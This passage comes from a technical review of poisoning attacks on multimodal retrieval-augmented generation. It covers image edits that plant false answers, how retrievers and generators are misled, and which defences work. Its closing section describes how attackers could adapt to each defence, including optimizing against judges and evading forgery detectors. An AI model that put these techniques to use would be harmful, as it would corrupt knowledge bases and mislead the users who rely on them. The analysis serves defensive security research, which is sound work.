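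Vis-Poison builds the image with three models. The planner receives the question, the wrong answer and the photo, and describes the smallest edit that would make the wrong answer true. The editor, an image-editing model, makes that edit. The verifier judges whether the edited photo clearly supports the wrong answer. If not, the planner revises the edit using the verifier's explanation. The planner may change a sign already in the scene but may not add floating text.

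Liang and colleagues tested the planner and the verifier on 180 cases. Replacing the planner with a fixed instruction lowered the share of images that passed the verifier from 74% to 58%. The images that passed misled GPT-5.4 74% of the time when it received them, compared with 60% for all 180 images. By these figures, only about nine of the 46 rejected images would have worked, so the verifier mostly removes images that would have failed.

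### Why the retriever barely registers the edit

The question asks what colour the roof is but names neither red nor green, so changing one to the other gives the retriever little reason to score the photo differently. If I is the original photo and I′ the edited one, direct embedding changes the score by

T(q) · [V(I′) − V(I)]

Suppose the two photos' vectors have a cosine of 0.98. The difference between them then has a length of √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.20. The score would fall by the full 0.20 only if this difference pointed directly away from the question. If it has a cosine of −0.05 with the question, the score falls by 0.01, from the genuine photo's 0.30 to 0.29. (These numbers are invented.)

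Embedding models also tend to represent a picture's overall subject better than its details. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) reports that CLIP relies on general labels much more than on descriptions of details such as "blue eyes". In tests with simple shapes, *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) found that CLIP's most common error was confusing pentagons with hexagons.

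Some systems index a caption instead. If a model writes it before any question is asked, the caption may omit details that later matter. Li and Zhang (2026) found in *GEASS* that generic captions describe the main content of a scene but leave out small or peripheral objects, and omit smaller objects more often. In one of their examples, a user asks the colour of a milk jug's cap, which the caption doesn't mention. If the caption of the lighthouse photo doesn't mention the roof, the red and green versions can have the same caption and therefore the same score.

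Short captions lose the most information about an image. In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer questions about images from captions alone. The model scored 54 out of 100 with very short captions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 79 with detailed ones. The caption pipeline in the Vis-Poison tests uses concise summaries, which probably fall between the two.

*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei et al., 2025) found that vision-language models focus more on the region containing the answer when they answer a question about an image than when they describe the image in general terms, even if their answer is wrong. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found a similar focus in the models' deeper layers. The generator may therefore attend closely to the part of the photo that the captioner left out.

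The edited detail still has to be large enough for the model to make out. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o got 66% of questions right when the answer took up less than 0.5% of the image, and 73% when it took up between 0.5% and 5%. The older LLaVA-1.5 got 39% and 48% right. The best edits for the attacker are therefore too minor to appear in a caption but easy to make out when a question is about them.

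The gap between captioning and answering helps the attacker only if the generator receives the image itself. If the system passes on only its own caption, an edit that the caption omits has no effect. *Read Before You Use* (2026) took 245 images that each contained the answer to a question and replaced them with generated captions. Depending on the captioner, only 61% to 67% of the captions still contained enough information to answer the question.

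Passing on the caption with the image could also weaken the attack a little. In Li and Zhang's tests, when a generic caption was added, models got wrong 14% to 21% of the detail questions they had answered correctly from the image alone, because the caption drew attention away from the image. A generator distracted in this way might miss a roof's color, whether green or red.

### The choice of retriever matters more than the choice of generator

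The questions and source photos come from WebQA. Liang and colleagues planted the edited photos among 1,000, 10,000 or 30,000 images from COCO or Flickr30k, two collections of everyday photos. One pipeline used a model to caption every image, then searched the captions. The other embedded the images directly with CLIP, SigLIP or a Qwen3-VL embedding model. Both pipelines gave the generator the retrieved image itself, apparently one per question in the main tests.

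The six generators were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.5-397B, Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K2.6. The table shows the results with 30,000 images. The ranges span the captioners or embedding models, and those in the last column also span the generators.

| Pipeline | Knowledge base | Retrieval success | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | COCO | 57.2–79.8% | 40.16–58.89% |
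| Captions | Flickr30k | 67.0–88.0% | 47.06–65.40% |
| Direct embedding | COCO | 66.75–84.05% | 45.63–61.19% |
| Direct embedding | Flickr30k | 70.87–87.70% | 48.10–63.89% |

With direct embedding on COCO, the generators' highest success rates were all between 57% and 61%. Changing the embedding model made a larger difference, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it moved the rate from 46% to 59%. The newest embedding model, Qwen3-VL, retrieved the edited photos most often; a retriever that is better at finding relevant photos also finds relevant photos that someone has edited.

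### Multiplying the two success rates

With the edited photo placed directly in its context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the attacker's answer 69.5% of the time. On COCO, the best embedding model retrieved 84.05% of the photos. If retrieval and persuasion were unrelated, the end-to-end rate would be

0.8405 × 0.695 ≈ 0.584, or 58.4%

The attack succeeded in 743 of 1,260 cases (58.97%), compared with a prediction of 736. The retriever returned 1,059 of the photos. If the attack succeeded only when the photo was retrieved, the success rate among retrieved photos was 743/1,059, or 70.2%, almost the same as the 69.5% for all photos.

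The other generators give similar results. With direct embedding, all 24 of the lowest and highest rates reported for the largest knowledge bases are within 0.8 percentage points of the product, assuming that they come from the embedding models with the lowest and highest retrieval rates. With captions, the measured rates are 0.2 to 2.1 points above the product, so the retrieved photos may be slightly more persuasive than the rest.

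Whether the retriever returns a photo therefore barely predicts whether the photo will mislead the generator. This would be expected if different parts of the photo were responsible for getting it retrieved and for misleading the generator. There is no sign of the interference that appeared when Shereen and colleagues optimized the same pixels against both ColPali and a generator.

However, the product can't rule out a conflict within each image. If every edit made its photo slightly harder to retrieve, the retrieval rate would fall but the product would still match. A direct test would compare how often the same system retrieves the original photo and the edited one when each is planted alone.

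### Which edits work

The 1,260 cases cover nine types of edit, with 140 cases of each. The table shows how often, averaged over all six generators, the generator gave the attacker's answer when the edited photo was in the context.

| Type of edit | Example | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | A pub's red downspouts become black | 86.9% |
| Replacement | Rembrandt holds a sword instead of a book | 83.0% |
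| Sign | A street sign shows a different name | 78.6% |
| Surface | The spiral on a mantis's back becomes a star | 76.3% |
| Person | Three medalists have facial hair instead of two | 74.0% |
| Shape | A bird's tail becomes shorter than its body | 59.2% |
| Scene | Light falls on an arch from above instead of from its base | 58.7% |
| Count | A coin has an even number of stars instead of an odd number | 58.0% |
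| Layout | A station clock moves from the middle to the far left | 53.9% |

With 140 cases per type, each rate has a margin of error of about six to eight points. The difference between the first five types and the last four is clear, but the order within each group is uncertain. The average over all types is 69.8%. Colour edits are much easier to obtain than layout edits, and weighting each type by its share of all the images Liang and colleagues built would raise the average to about 73%.

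Liang and colleagues suggest that the weaker edits require more precise spatial, numerical or structural reasoning. Work on counting supports this. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) edited images to give familiar things an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, counted correctly in 49.5% of the edited images, compared with 97.5% for people. In 39.1% of cases, the models gave the usual number instead.

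Adding a part misled the models more often than removing one. They gave the usual count for 22% to 36% of additions, compared with 64% to 67% of removals. An attacker who wants a false count would therefore do better to add a part.

Some of the weaker edits may also not clearly show the wrong answer, even though the verifier accepted them. A generator that doesn't give that answer may then be describing the photo accurately. The verifier agreed with people less well than the answer judge did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 compared with 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

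### Overriding an answer the model already knew

Without any image, the six generators answered an average of 49.3% of the questions correctly. On those questions, the edited photo led them to the attacker's answer 62.4% of the time (59.6% to 65.1% across the generators). These averages imply a rate of about 77% on the questions they couldn't answer without an image. Knowing the answer therefore lowered the attack's success rate by only about 15 percentage points.

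A correct answer without an image can also be a lucky guess. For example, a guess about whether a coin has an odd or even number of stars will be right half the time. If an image changes such an answer, that doesn't show that it overrode knowledge. The questions that Liang and colleagues class as easy give a cleaner measure, because the generators answered 78.1% of them correctly without an image, compared with 20.6% of the hard ones. The override rate on the easy questions was 60.6%, so lucky guesses don't explain much of the result.

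The instructions also matter, because the system told the generators to answer from the retrieved image and they mostly did. Retrieval is supposed to work this way, since a system that relied on its own memory instead couldn't correct outdated facts. Genuine photos raised average accuracy from 49.3% to 83.6%. A generator that ignored pictures that contradicted its memory would be harder to mislead but would lose some of this gain.

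Still, obedience to instructions can't be the whole explanation. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, to five small open models and asked what colour the object usually is. The models were right 92% to 96% of the time when the object had its normal colour, but 18% to 56% when it was recoloured.

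Lietzow and colleagues found that answers from memory depended on only 2.5% to 4.8% of each model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the input. When those heads were disabled, 68% to 96% of the answers from memory switched to the colour in the picture, but at most 7.5% of the answers based on the picture switched to the remembered colour. These models follow the image by default, and memory has to override it. This may help explain why colour edits work so well, although all five models are far smaller than the generators in the Vis-Poison tests.

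Text in an image can also be more persuasive than the same text typed out, though this depends on the model. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave models passages that contradicted what they had learned in training, either as ordinary text or as a picture of the text. GPT-5.4 followed the picture 36% more often on one dataset and 8% more often on the other. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the picture was 2.5 times as effective on one dataset and 1.6 times as effective on the other. GPT-4o followed the typed version more often on one dataset, and LLaVA models did so on both. The study used pictures of text, so it is poor evidence about edits such as repainting a roof, but it suggests that an attacker who controls only the image isn't necessarily at a disadvantage with newer generators.

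In the counting results from Alzahrani and colleagues, models often give the memorized number of legs for a dog, whatever the picture shows. Most Vis-Poison questions concern a particular building, painting or coin, about which a model's memory is probably much weaker. The 62.4% rate is therefore better evidence about obscure facts than about familiar ones.

### How much the test leaves out

The success rates cover only images the attacker managed to build. Of 6,046 attempts, 4,416 (73%) produced a photo that passed the verifier, and the 1,260 cases come from these. If every failed attempt counted as a failed attack, end-to-end success would be about 29% to 48%. That range is probably too low, because the attacker learns of the failure before planting anything and can try another photo or another wrong answer. The failures matter most to an attacker who needs a specific false answer to a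 specific question.

The knowledge bases were also small. On COCO, enlarging the knowledge base from 1,000 to 30,000 images lowered the retrieval rate from 89% to 67% with CLIP, and from 95% to 84% with Qwen3-VL. The Poisoned-MRAG tests used a collection of about 480,000 images. If the rate kept falling by as much per doubling as it did between 10,000 and 30,000 images, it would be roughly 47% with CLIP and 73% with Qwen3-VL at that size. This extrapolation is crude, and the type of image also matters. Few everyday photos compete with a picture of a named pub, but an encyclopedia would include images of many other pubs.

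The most important omission is the genuine photo, which doesn't seem to have been in the knowledge base alongside its edited copy. The source images come from WebQA, while the rest of the knowledge base comes from COCO or Flickr30k. The retrieval rates also suggest that the original was absent. On the smallest Flickr30k knowledge base, Qwen3-VL retrieved the edited photo for 96.9% of questions. If the original had been there, it would have had a nearly identical score and should have ranked first about half the time.

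In the Port Ellery example, the genuine photo scores 0.30, the edited one 0.29 and a photo of another lighthouse 0.22. The edited photo comes first only if the genuine one is absent. Suppose instead that the edited photo beats its original half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the best embedding model on COCO, the end-to-end rate would then fall from 59% to about

0.5 × 0.8405 × 0.695 ≈ 29%

The MM-PoisonRAG tests did include the genuine images, and an unoptimized false image ranked first for 36% of questions. The images and questions were different, but this result suggests that halving the retrieval rate is a reasonable guess.

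A system that retrieves several images would probably return both the original and the edited version. Liang and colleagues found that a larger context weakened the attack only modestly, but the additional images came from COCO and were probably unrelated to the question. Carragher, Rao and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this case in *KOALA*. They altered objects in WebQA photos and, for questions that draw on two images, gave models one altered and one unaltered image. The models almost never pointed out the contradiction and tended to choose between the two answers at random.

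Those models were older and smaller than most of the six generators here, so newer ones may handle the contradiction better. If they don't, the attacker would still succeed on a good share of questions even when the generator also receives the genuine photo. The published rates apply more directly where the genuine photo is missing, because either nobody has added one or the attacker can replace the existing file with the edited one.

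## Which defences stop retrieval and which stop the false answer

A defence can either keep a poisoned entry from being retrieved or limit its effect on the answer after retrieval. Some defences seem designed to do one of these but in practice do the other. Most published tests use attacks built for an undefended system, so the defences may do worse against an attacker who knows about them.

### Paraphrasing, duplicate removal and purification

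Liu and colleagues tested several defences against both versions of Poisoned-MRAG. The poisoned image-caption pair contains the user's own photo in the dirty-label version and a perturbed image that fits the caption in the clean-label version. The paraphrasing defence used GPT-4 to reword each question five ways before retrieval. Duplicate removal deleted entries with identical image files. Purification altered every image in the OVEN knowledge base to remove perturbations, then used a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to restore the content.

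The table shows results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator. As before, the retrieval rate is based on places in the results. The purification figures are calculated from the reported drops.

| Dataset, defence | Dirty-label: retrieved | Dirty-label: end-to-end success | Clean-label: retrieved | Clean-label: end-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek, none | 100% | 98% | 97% | 94% |
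| InfoSeek, paraphrasing | 100% | 95% | 79% | 74% |
| InfoSeek, duplicate removal | 33% | 54% | 97% | 94% |
| OVEN, none | 100% | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| OVEN, paraphrasing | 100% | 95% | 95% | 87% |
| OVEN, duplicate removal | 33% | 78% | 95% | 88% |
| OVEN, purification | 73% | 92% | 30% | 22% |

Paraphrasing makes the question less similar to the copy of it in the planted caption. The dirty-label pair can still be retrieved because its photo matches exactly. Even when Liu and colleagues left the question out of the caption, dirty-label pairs filled 75% of the retrieval slots on InfoSeek. Clean-label pairs without the question filled only 42% there but 71% on OVEN, which may be why paraphrasing hurt them only on InfoSeek.

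Duplicate removal reduced false answers but did not stop retrieval. The filter left one dirty-label pair per query, and the system still retrieved it every time. The attack succeeded less often because two clean pairs now appeared beside the dirty one, but it still worked on more than half of the InfoSeek queries. The filter removes only exact duplicates, so an attacker could avoid it by changing one pixel in each copy.

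Of these three defences, only purification stopped most clean-label attacks. It had little effect on the dirty-label version, which has no perturbation to remove, and it lowered accuracy from 82% to 70% when there was no attack. Liu and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding for large systems, because purifying 335,135 images took 23 hours on four GPUs. But that is about one GPU-second per image, needed only once, when the image enters the knowledge base, so the lost accuracy seems the more serious drawback.

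Shereen and colleagues also tested paraphrasing the question, using their uncaptioned page images. Retrieval barely changed, except that the targeted image for ColPali ranked first 20% of the time, down from as much as 60%. The answers seem to have become less similar to the attacker's, although the paper reports no change. In its tables, average similarity to the attacker's answer over the nine model pairs, with the image in the context, was 0.87 for the original question and 0.60 for the paraphrased one. The size of this drop is uncertain because similarity scores for unrelated questions also differ between the two tables, possibly because the target answers were different. Paraphrasing also reduced the share of questions for which the three retrievers ranked a relevant page first, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

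### Changing what the retriever compares

Liu and colleagues also changed how the system uses the user's photo and question. One design searches with the photo alone and another with the question alone. A third runs both searches and merges the top three results from each. They tested the three designs on 20 InfoSeek queries, so each query changes the success rate or accuracy by five percentage points.

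| Search uses | Dirty-label: retrieved | Dirty-label: success | Clean-label: retrieved | Clean-label: success | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo and question together | 100% | 100% | 97% | 95% | 95% |
| Photo only | 93% | 85% | 55% | 60% | 35% |
| Question only | 30% | 40% | 57% | 75% | 15% |
| Both separately, then merged | 62% | 85% | 56% | 65% | 60% |

Each version of the attack resists a different search because each search keeps different terms of the four-term CLIP-SF score. A photo-only search keeps the two terms that contain the user's photo. In the Port Ellery example, the dirty-label pair then leads with 1.00 + 0.26 = 1.26, ahead of the best clean pair at 1.06 and the clean-label pair at 1.01. A question-only search keeps the other two terms. The clean-label pair then leads with 0.80 + 0.30 = 1.10, ahead of the dirty-label pair at 1.02, because PGD has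 moved the clean-label image towards the question as well as the photo.

None of these designs is a practical defence. If the retriever ignores the photo, the question "Which harbour does this lighthouse stand in?" fits every lighthouse, so ordinary accuracy falls sharply. The merged search keeps the most accuracy, but the attacks still succeed on 65% to 85% of queries.

Other defences check or retrain the retriever without removing any of its input. Liu, Lai and colleagues compared two of these. They adapted RoCLIP, a training method for image-text encoders, to rerank results by matching each image with its most consistent caption. Their own method, DSPrompt, keeps the retriever's parameters fixed and adds a small set of trainable vectors to each layer. During training, a simulated attacker repeatedly makes new poisoned pairs against the current version of the retriever, and the added vectors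 are adjusted so that those pairs rank lower. The table shows end-to-end attack success.

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | DSPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEye, class version, Places365 | 81% | 26% | 7% |
| PoisonedEye, class version, ImageNet | 63% | 32% | 4% |
| MM-PoisonRAG, universal, WebQA | 87% | 38% | 0.6% |
| Poisoned-MRAG, clean-label, InfoSeek | 60% | 58% | 12% |

RoCLIP barely affected the clean-label attack, whose images match their captions. DSPrompt worked against all three attacks, although its training simulated only the PoisonedEye type. On Places365, it lowered the poisoned pairs' average similarity to the query from 0.68 to 0.53, while the clean pairs' average fell only from 0.67 to 0.64.

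DSPrompt preserves the system's normal answers better on some datasets than on others. With the defence on and the attack running, 93% to 95% of answers in the PoisonedEye tests matched those from a clean, undefended system, but only 80% did on WebQA and 70% on InfoSeek. The attack succeeded on 12% of InfoSeek queries, so at least 18% of the answers changed for some other reason. DSPrompt also made queries take 1.85 times as long.

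DSPrompt makes the encoder less sensitive to adversarial perturbations. It would probably help much less against the dirty-label pair or an edited photo from Vis-Poison, which score well because they actually resemble the query. Liu, Lai and colleagues did not test it against either.

DSPrompt nearly eliminated the universal MM-PoisonRAG attack, which limits the claim in Ha and colleagues' ACL abstract that both the localized and the universal attacks bypass existing defences. DSPrompt was published a month after their paper.

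### Larger contexts

Retrieving more entries gives the generator more evidence to compare with the poisoned entry, but it also makes the poisoned entry more likely to be retrieved, as it did for M3Att. Retrieving more therefore helps only if the extra evidence weakens the false answer by more than the extra places help the attacker.

Retrieving additional pages can completely neutralize an image optimized to appear alone. Shereen and colleagues raised the number of retrieved pages from one to five in a system with CLIP and SmolVLM. They then repeated the attack with four random pages in the simulated context, so that the image was optimized to work alongside other pages. The table shows average similarity to the attacker's answer over five starting images, where 1.00 is a word-for-word match.

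| Attack | Context used in optimization | One page retrieved | Five pages retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | One page | 1.00 | −0.05 |
| Targeted | Five pages | 0.79 | 0.57 (best image 1.00) |
| Universal | One page | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| Universal | Five pages | 0.78 | 0.54 (best image 1.00) |

The adapted attack recovered a little over half of the lost similarity on average, and with its best images the generated answer matched the attacker's exactly. An attacker who can test several starting images on a copy of the system would plant the best one, so the average understates the threat. But adapting the attack worked only with CLIP. With ColPali and GME, the average with five pages was never above 0.02, even for images optimized for five pages.

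Giving the generator more context reduces an attack's success less when the false claim appears in ordinary words or pictures. Liang and colleagues took 180 cases in which Vis-Poison's edited photo ranked first and gave the generators the top three images instead of only the first. The average success rate fell from 70.6% to 63.1%, with drops ranging from 3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-397B to 11 for Llama 4 Maverick. The test leaves out cases where the edited photo ranked second or third, in which a larger context would help the attacker by including that photo.

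The number of planted entries also matters. With five planted pairs and a context of more than five pairs, the success rate of Poisoned-MRAG's clean-label version fell to about 30% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 60% with the weaker Claude 3 Haiku. The dirty-label version stayed above 80% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Liu and colleagues planted ten pairs, both versions stayed near 100% at every context size they tried.

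### Model judges

A system can also use a vision-language model to check the result before the user receives it. Shereen and colleagues used one as a judge to answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the answer is relevant to the user's question, whether the retrieved image is relevant to that question, and whether the answer is faithful to the image. The table shows how often targeted attacks passed the first check.

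| Judge | Attack ignores judges | Attack optimized against other judges | Attack optimized against this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 1% | 1% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3% | 3% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 22% | 20% | 99% |

To fool a judge, the attacker adds a third term to the loss. A natural choice is −log Pr("yes"), which MM-PoisonRAG uses for the reranker, since the judge and the reranker both give a yes-or-no verdict on text and an image. The term works only against the judge it was optimized for. Shereen and colleagues' results suggest that a judge unknown to the attacker could still catch these images, at least when the attacker optimizes against a different one. Their conclusion that judges do not make the system more robust therefore seems too strong.

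But the test may overstate how well judges work. A false answer on the right subject should count as relevant, so a pass rate of 1% is surprisingly low. The judges may be strict enough to reject many ordinary answers too, but the comparison doesn't report a pass rate for those. It also doesn't show whether the images that fooled a judge were still retrieved, and still produced the false answer, as often as before.

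### Text checks and forgery detection

Filters that inspect an entry before anyone asks a question usually target the part that carries the false answer. In Vis-Poison, that part is a detail in a photo. Liang and colleagues ran TruFor, a 2023 detector of manipulated images, on 180 edited photos, and it blocked seven (3.89%). The average score was 0.11, far below the default threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold would block more edited photos, but Liang and colleagues don't report how often TruFor flags genuine ones, so it's unclear how many of those would be blocked too.

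The text check used GPT-5.4 to caption each photo, then one model to look for malicious instructions in the caption and another to check its facts on the web. This blocked 41 of the 180 captions (22.78%). The captions often omit the edited detail, so they may contain no false statement to find. The figure for captions of genuine photos is also missing, and some of the 41 may have been false alarms.

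The same check blocked every sampled PoisonedEye entry, because the planted text contains instructions to the generator. It also frequently blocked PoisonedRAG and MM-PoisonRAG entries, which state the false claim in words. This is a second exception to the claim that MM-PoisonRAG bypasses existing defences. An attack that relies on a caption is easier to build than one that relies on pixels, but a text filter can inspect the caption.

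A false caption is harder to catch when it contains no instructions and resembles ordinary metadata. MM-MEPA's designers tested paraphrasing and a check of whether image and caption match, and neither reduced the attack much. Yang and colleagues report that M3Att withstood three filters, which clustered the images, clustered the texts, and compared each image with its text. This is plausible because the images lie near the centres of clusters, where an outlier filter is least likely to flag them, and the reports are lightly altered versions of genuine ones. None of these filters checks whether the medical claim is true.

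### Isolating entries from each other

In a normal system, the generator reads all the retrieved entries together, so one persuasive entry can affect how it treats the rest. An isolation defence runs the generator separately on each entry and combines the answers. RobustRAG, a 2024 defence for text, combines them by keeping the keywords they share or by averaging next-word probabilities.

Suppose the system retrieves five photos for the question about the Port Ellery roof. One is the planted photo with a green roof, one is genuine, and three show other lighthouses. If the generator declines to answer from the photos of other lighthouses, the vote is tied between "green" and "red". A second genuine photo would make "red" win, while with no genuine photo "green" would win with a single vote. A simple vote protects the system only when more of the retrieved entries produce the correct answer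 than the attacker's answer.

Isolation also removes one benefit of a larger context. An image optimized to appear alone fails among five pages, but an isolating system processes each page separately. The image would then probably produce the attacker's answer, though only as one vote in five. Shereen and colleagues expect a majority vote to expose their single-image attacks easily, but also to slow answers and perhaps reduce accuracy. They did not test this.

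Results from text-only RAG suggest that one poisoned document's vote can be enough to produce the false answer. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) tested single-document attacks against a defence modelled on RobustRAG, using 100 questions from each of three datasets. The paper's own attack succeeded on 43% of Natural Questions queries, 39% of HotpotQA queries and 20% of MS MARCO queries. CorruptRAG succeeded on 48% of Natural Questions queries and 34% of HotpotQA queries. Both attacks were built for undefended systems. They probably succeeded because few of the clean passages contained the correct answer, so b was often zero. The tests did not measure how the defence affected ordinary accuracy.

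IRAG, which Luo and colleagues presented at the ACM Web Conference in 2026, applies isolation to image-text pairs. Liu, Lai and colleagues say it combines image checks, explicit matching of each image with its text, and "hazard separation" across several references for the same query. According to Liang and colleagues, IRAG isolates the retrieved pairs to reduce the influence of poisoned text. A suspicious pair should then no longer affect how the generator processes the others.

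The method needs several redundant references per query, which is the b > a problem again. A popular landmark may have dozens of good entries, but a minor lighthouse may have only one. Matching images with texts should work best against dirty-label pairs, where a photo of Port Ellery has a caption about Saltby. It would be weaker against clean-label pairs, and weaker still against Vis-Poison, where the false evidence is in the picture and the system writes the caption. These are predictions from IRAG's design, because neither Liang and colleagues nor Liu, Lai and colleagues included it in their main experiments.

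### What an attacker who knows the defence can do

Many of these defences produce a number that an attacker can try to improve. If the number changes smoothly with the pixels, it can become another term in the loss:

L = λ_R L_ret + λ_G L_gen + λ_D L_def

L_def measures how strongly the defence reacts to the entry. For each defence, the table lists what the attacker could add and whether the tests of these attacks included an attacker prepared for that defence.

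| Defence | Attacker's response | Tested against a prepared attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Average both losses over several wordings | No |
| Duplicate removal | Make each copy slightly different | No |
| Purification | Compute the retrieval loss after purification | No |
| RoCLIP | Move the image closer to its own caption | Yes, with PoisonedEye |
| DSPrompt | Optimize against the new retriever | Only during the defence's training |
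| Larger context | Include other pages in the generation loss | Yes |
| Model judge | Raise the judge's probability of "yes" | Yes |
| Forgery detector or text check | Lower the detector's score, or discard entries that fail | No |
| Isolation | Plant more entries | No |

Attackers who prepared for the defence did well against larger contexts with CLIP and against known judges. RoCLIP held up better, stopping most PoisonedEye attacks on Places365 even though that attack's loss includes a caption-matching term. DSPrompt's training is adaptive, but the main results do not include images optimized against the finished retriever. An attacker who obtained that retriever could run PGD on it, which might raise the 7% attack success rate.

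An extra term also makes the attacker's other goals harder to meet. The targeted image optimized for five pages scored 0.79 when it was the only page retrieved, compared with 1.00 for the image optimized to appear alone. A defence that the attacker can optimize against may still be useful if passing it leaves too little of the budget for retrieval or for the false answer. To show this, researchers would have to report retrieval, answer success and the defence's pass rate for the same adapted images.

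Attacks without gradients can adapt by trial and error. Vis-Poison already discards photos that its verifier rejects, and an attacker with access to the forgery detector and text check could add them to that step. If each new edit had an independent 22.78% chance of failing the text check, the attacker would need an average of about 1.3 attempts per photo to pass it (1 / (1 − 0.2278)). Some questions would take more, because every edit that supports the false answer may be prominent enough to appear in the caption.

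Under isolation, each entry gets only one vote, so improving an entry that already reliably produces the false answer on its own gains the attacker no more votes. The attacker has to plant more entries and get each one retrieved, which is easy in Poisoned-MRAG's setting and harder for attacks designed around a single image.
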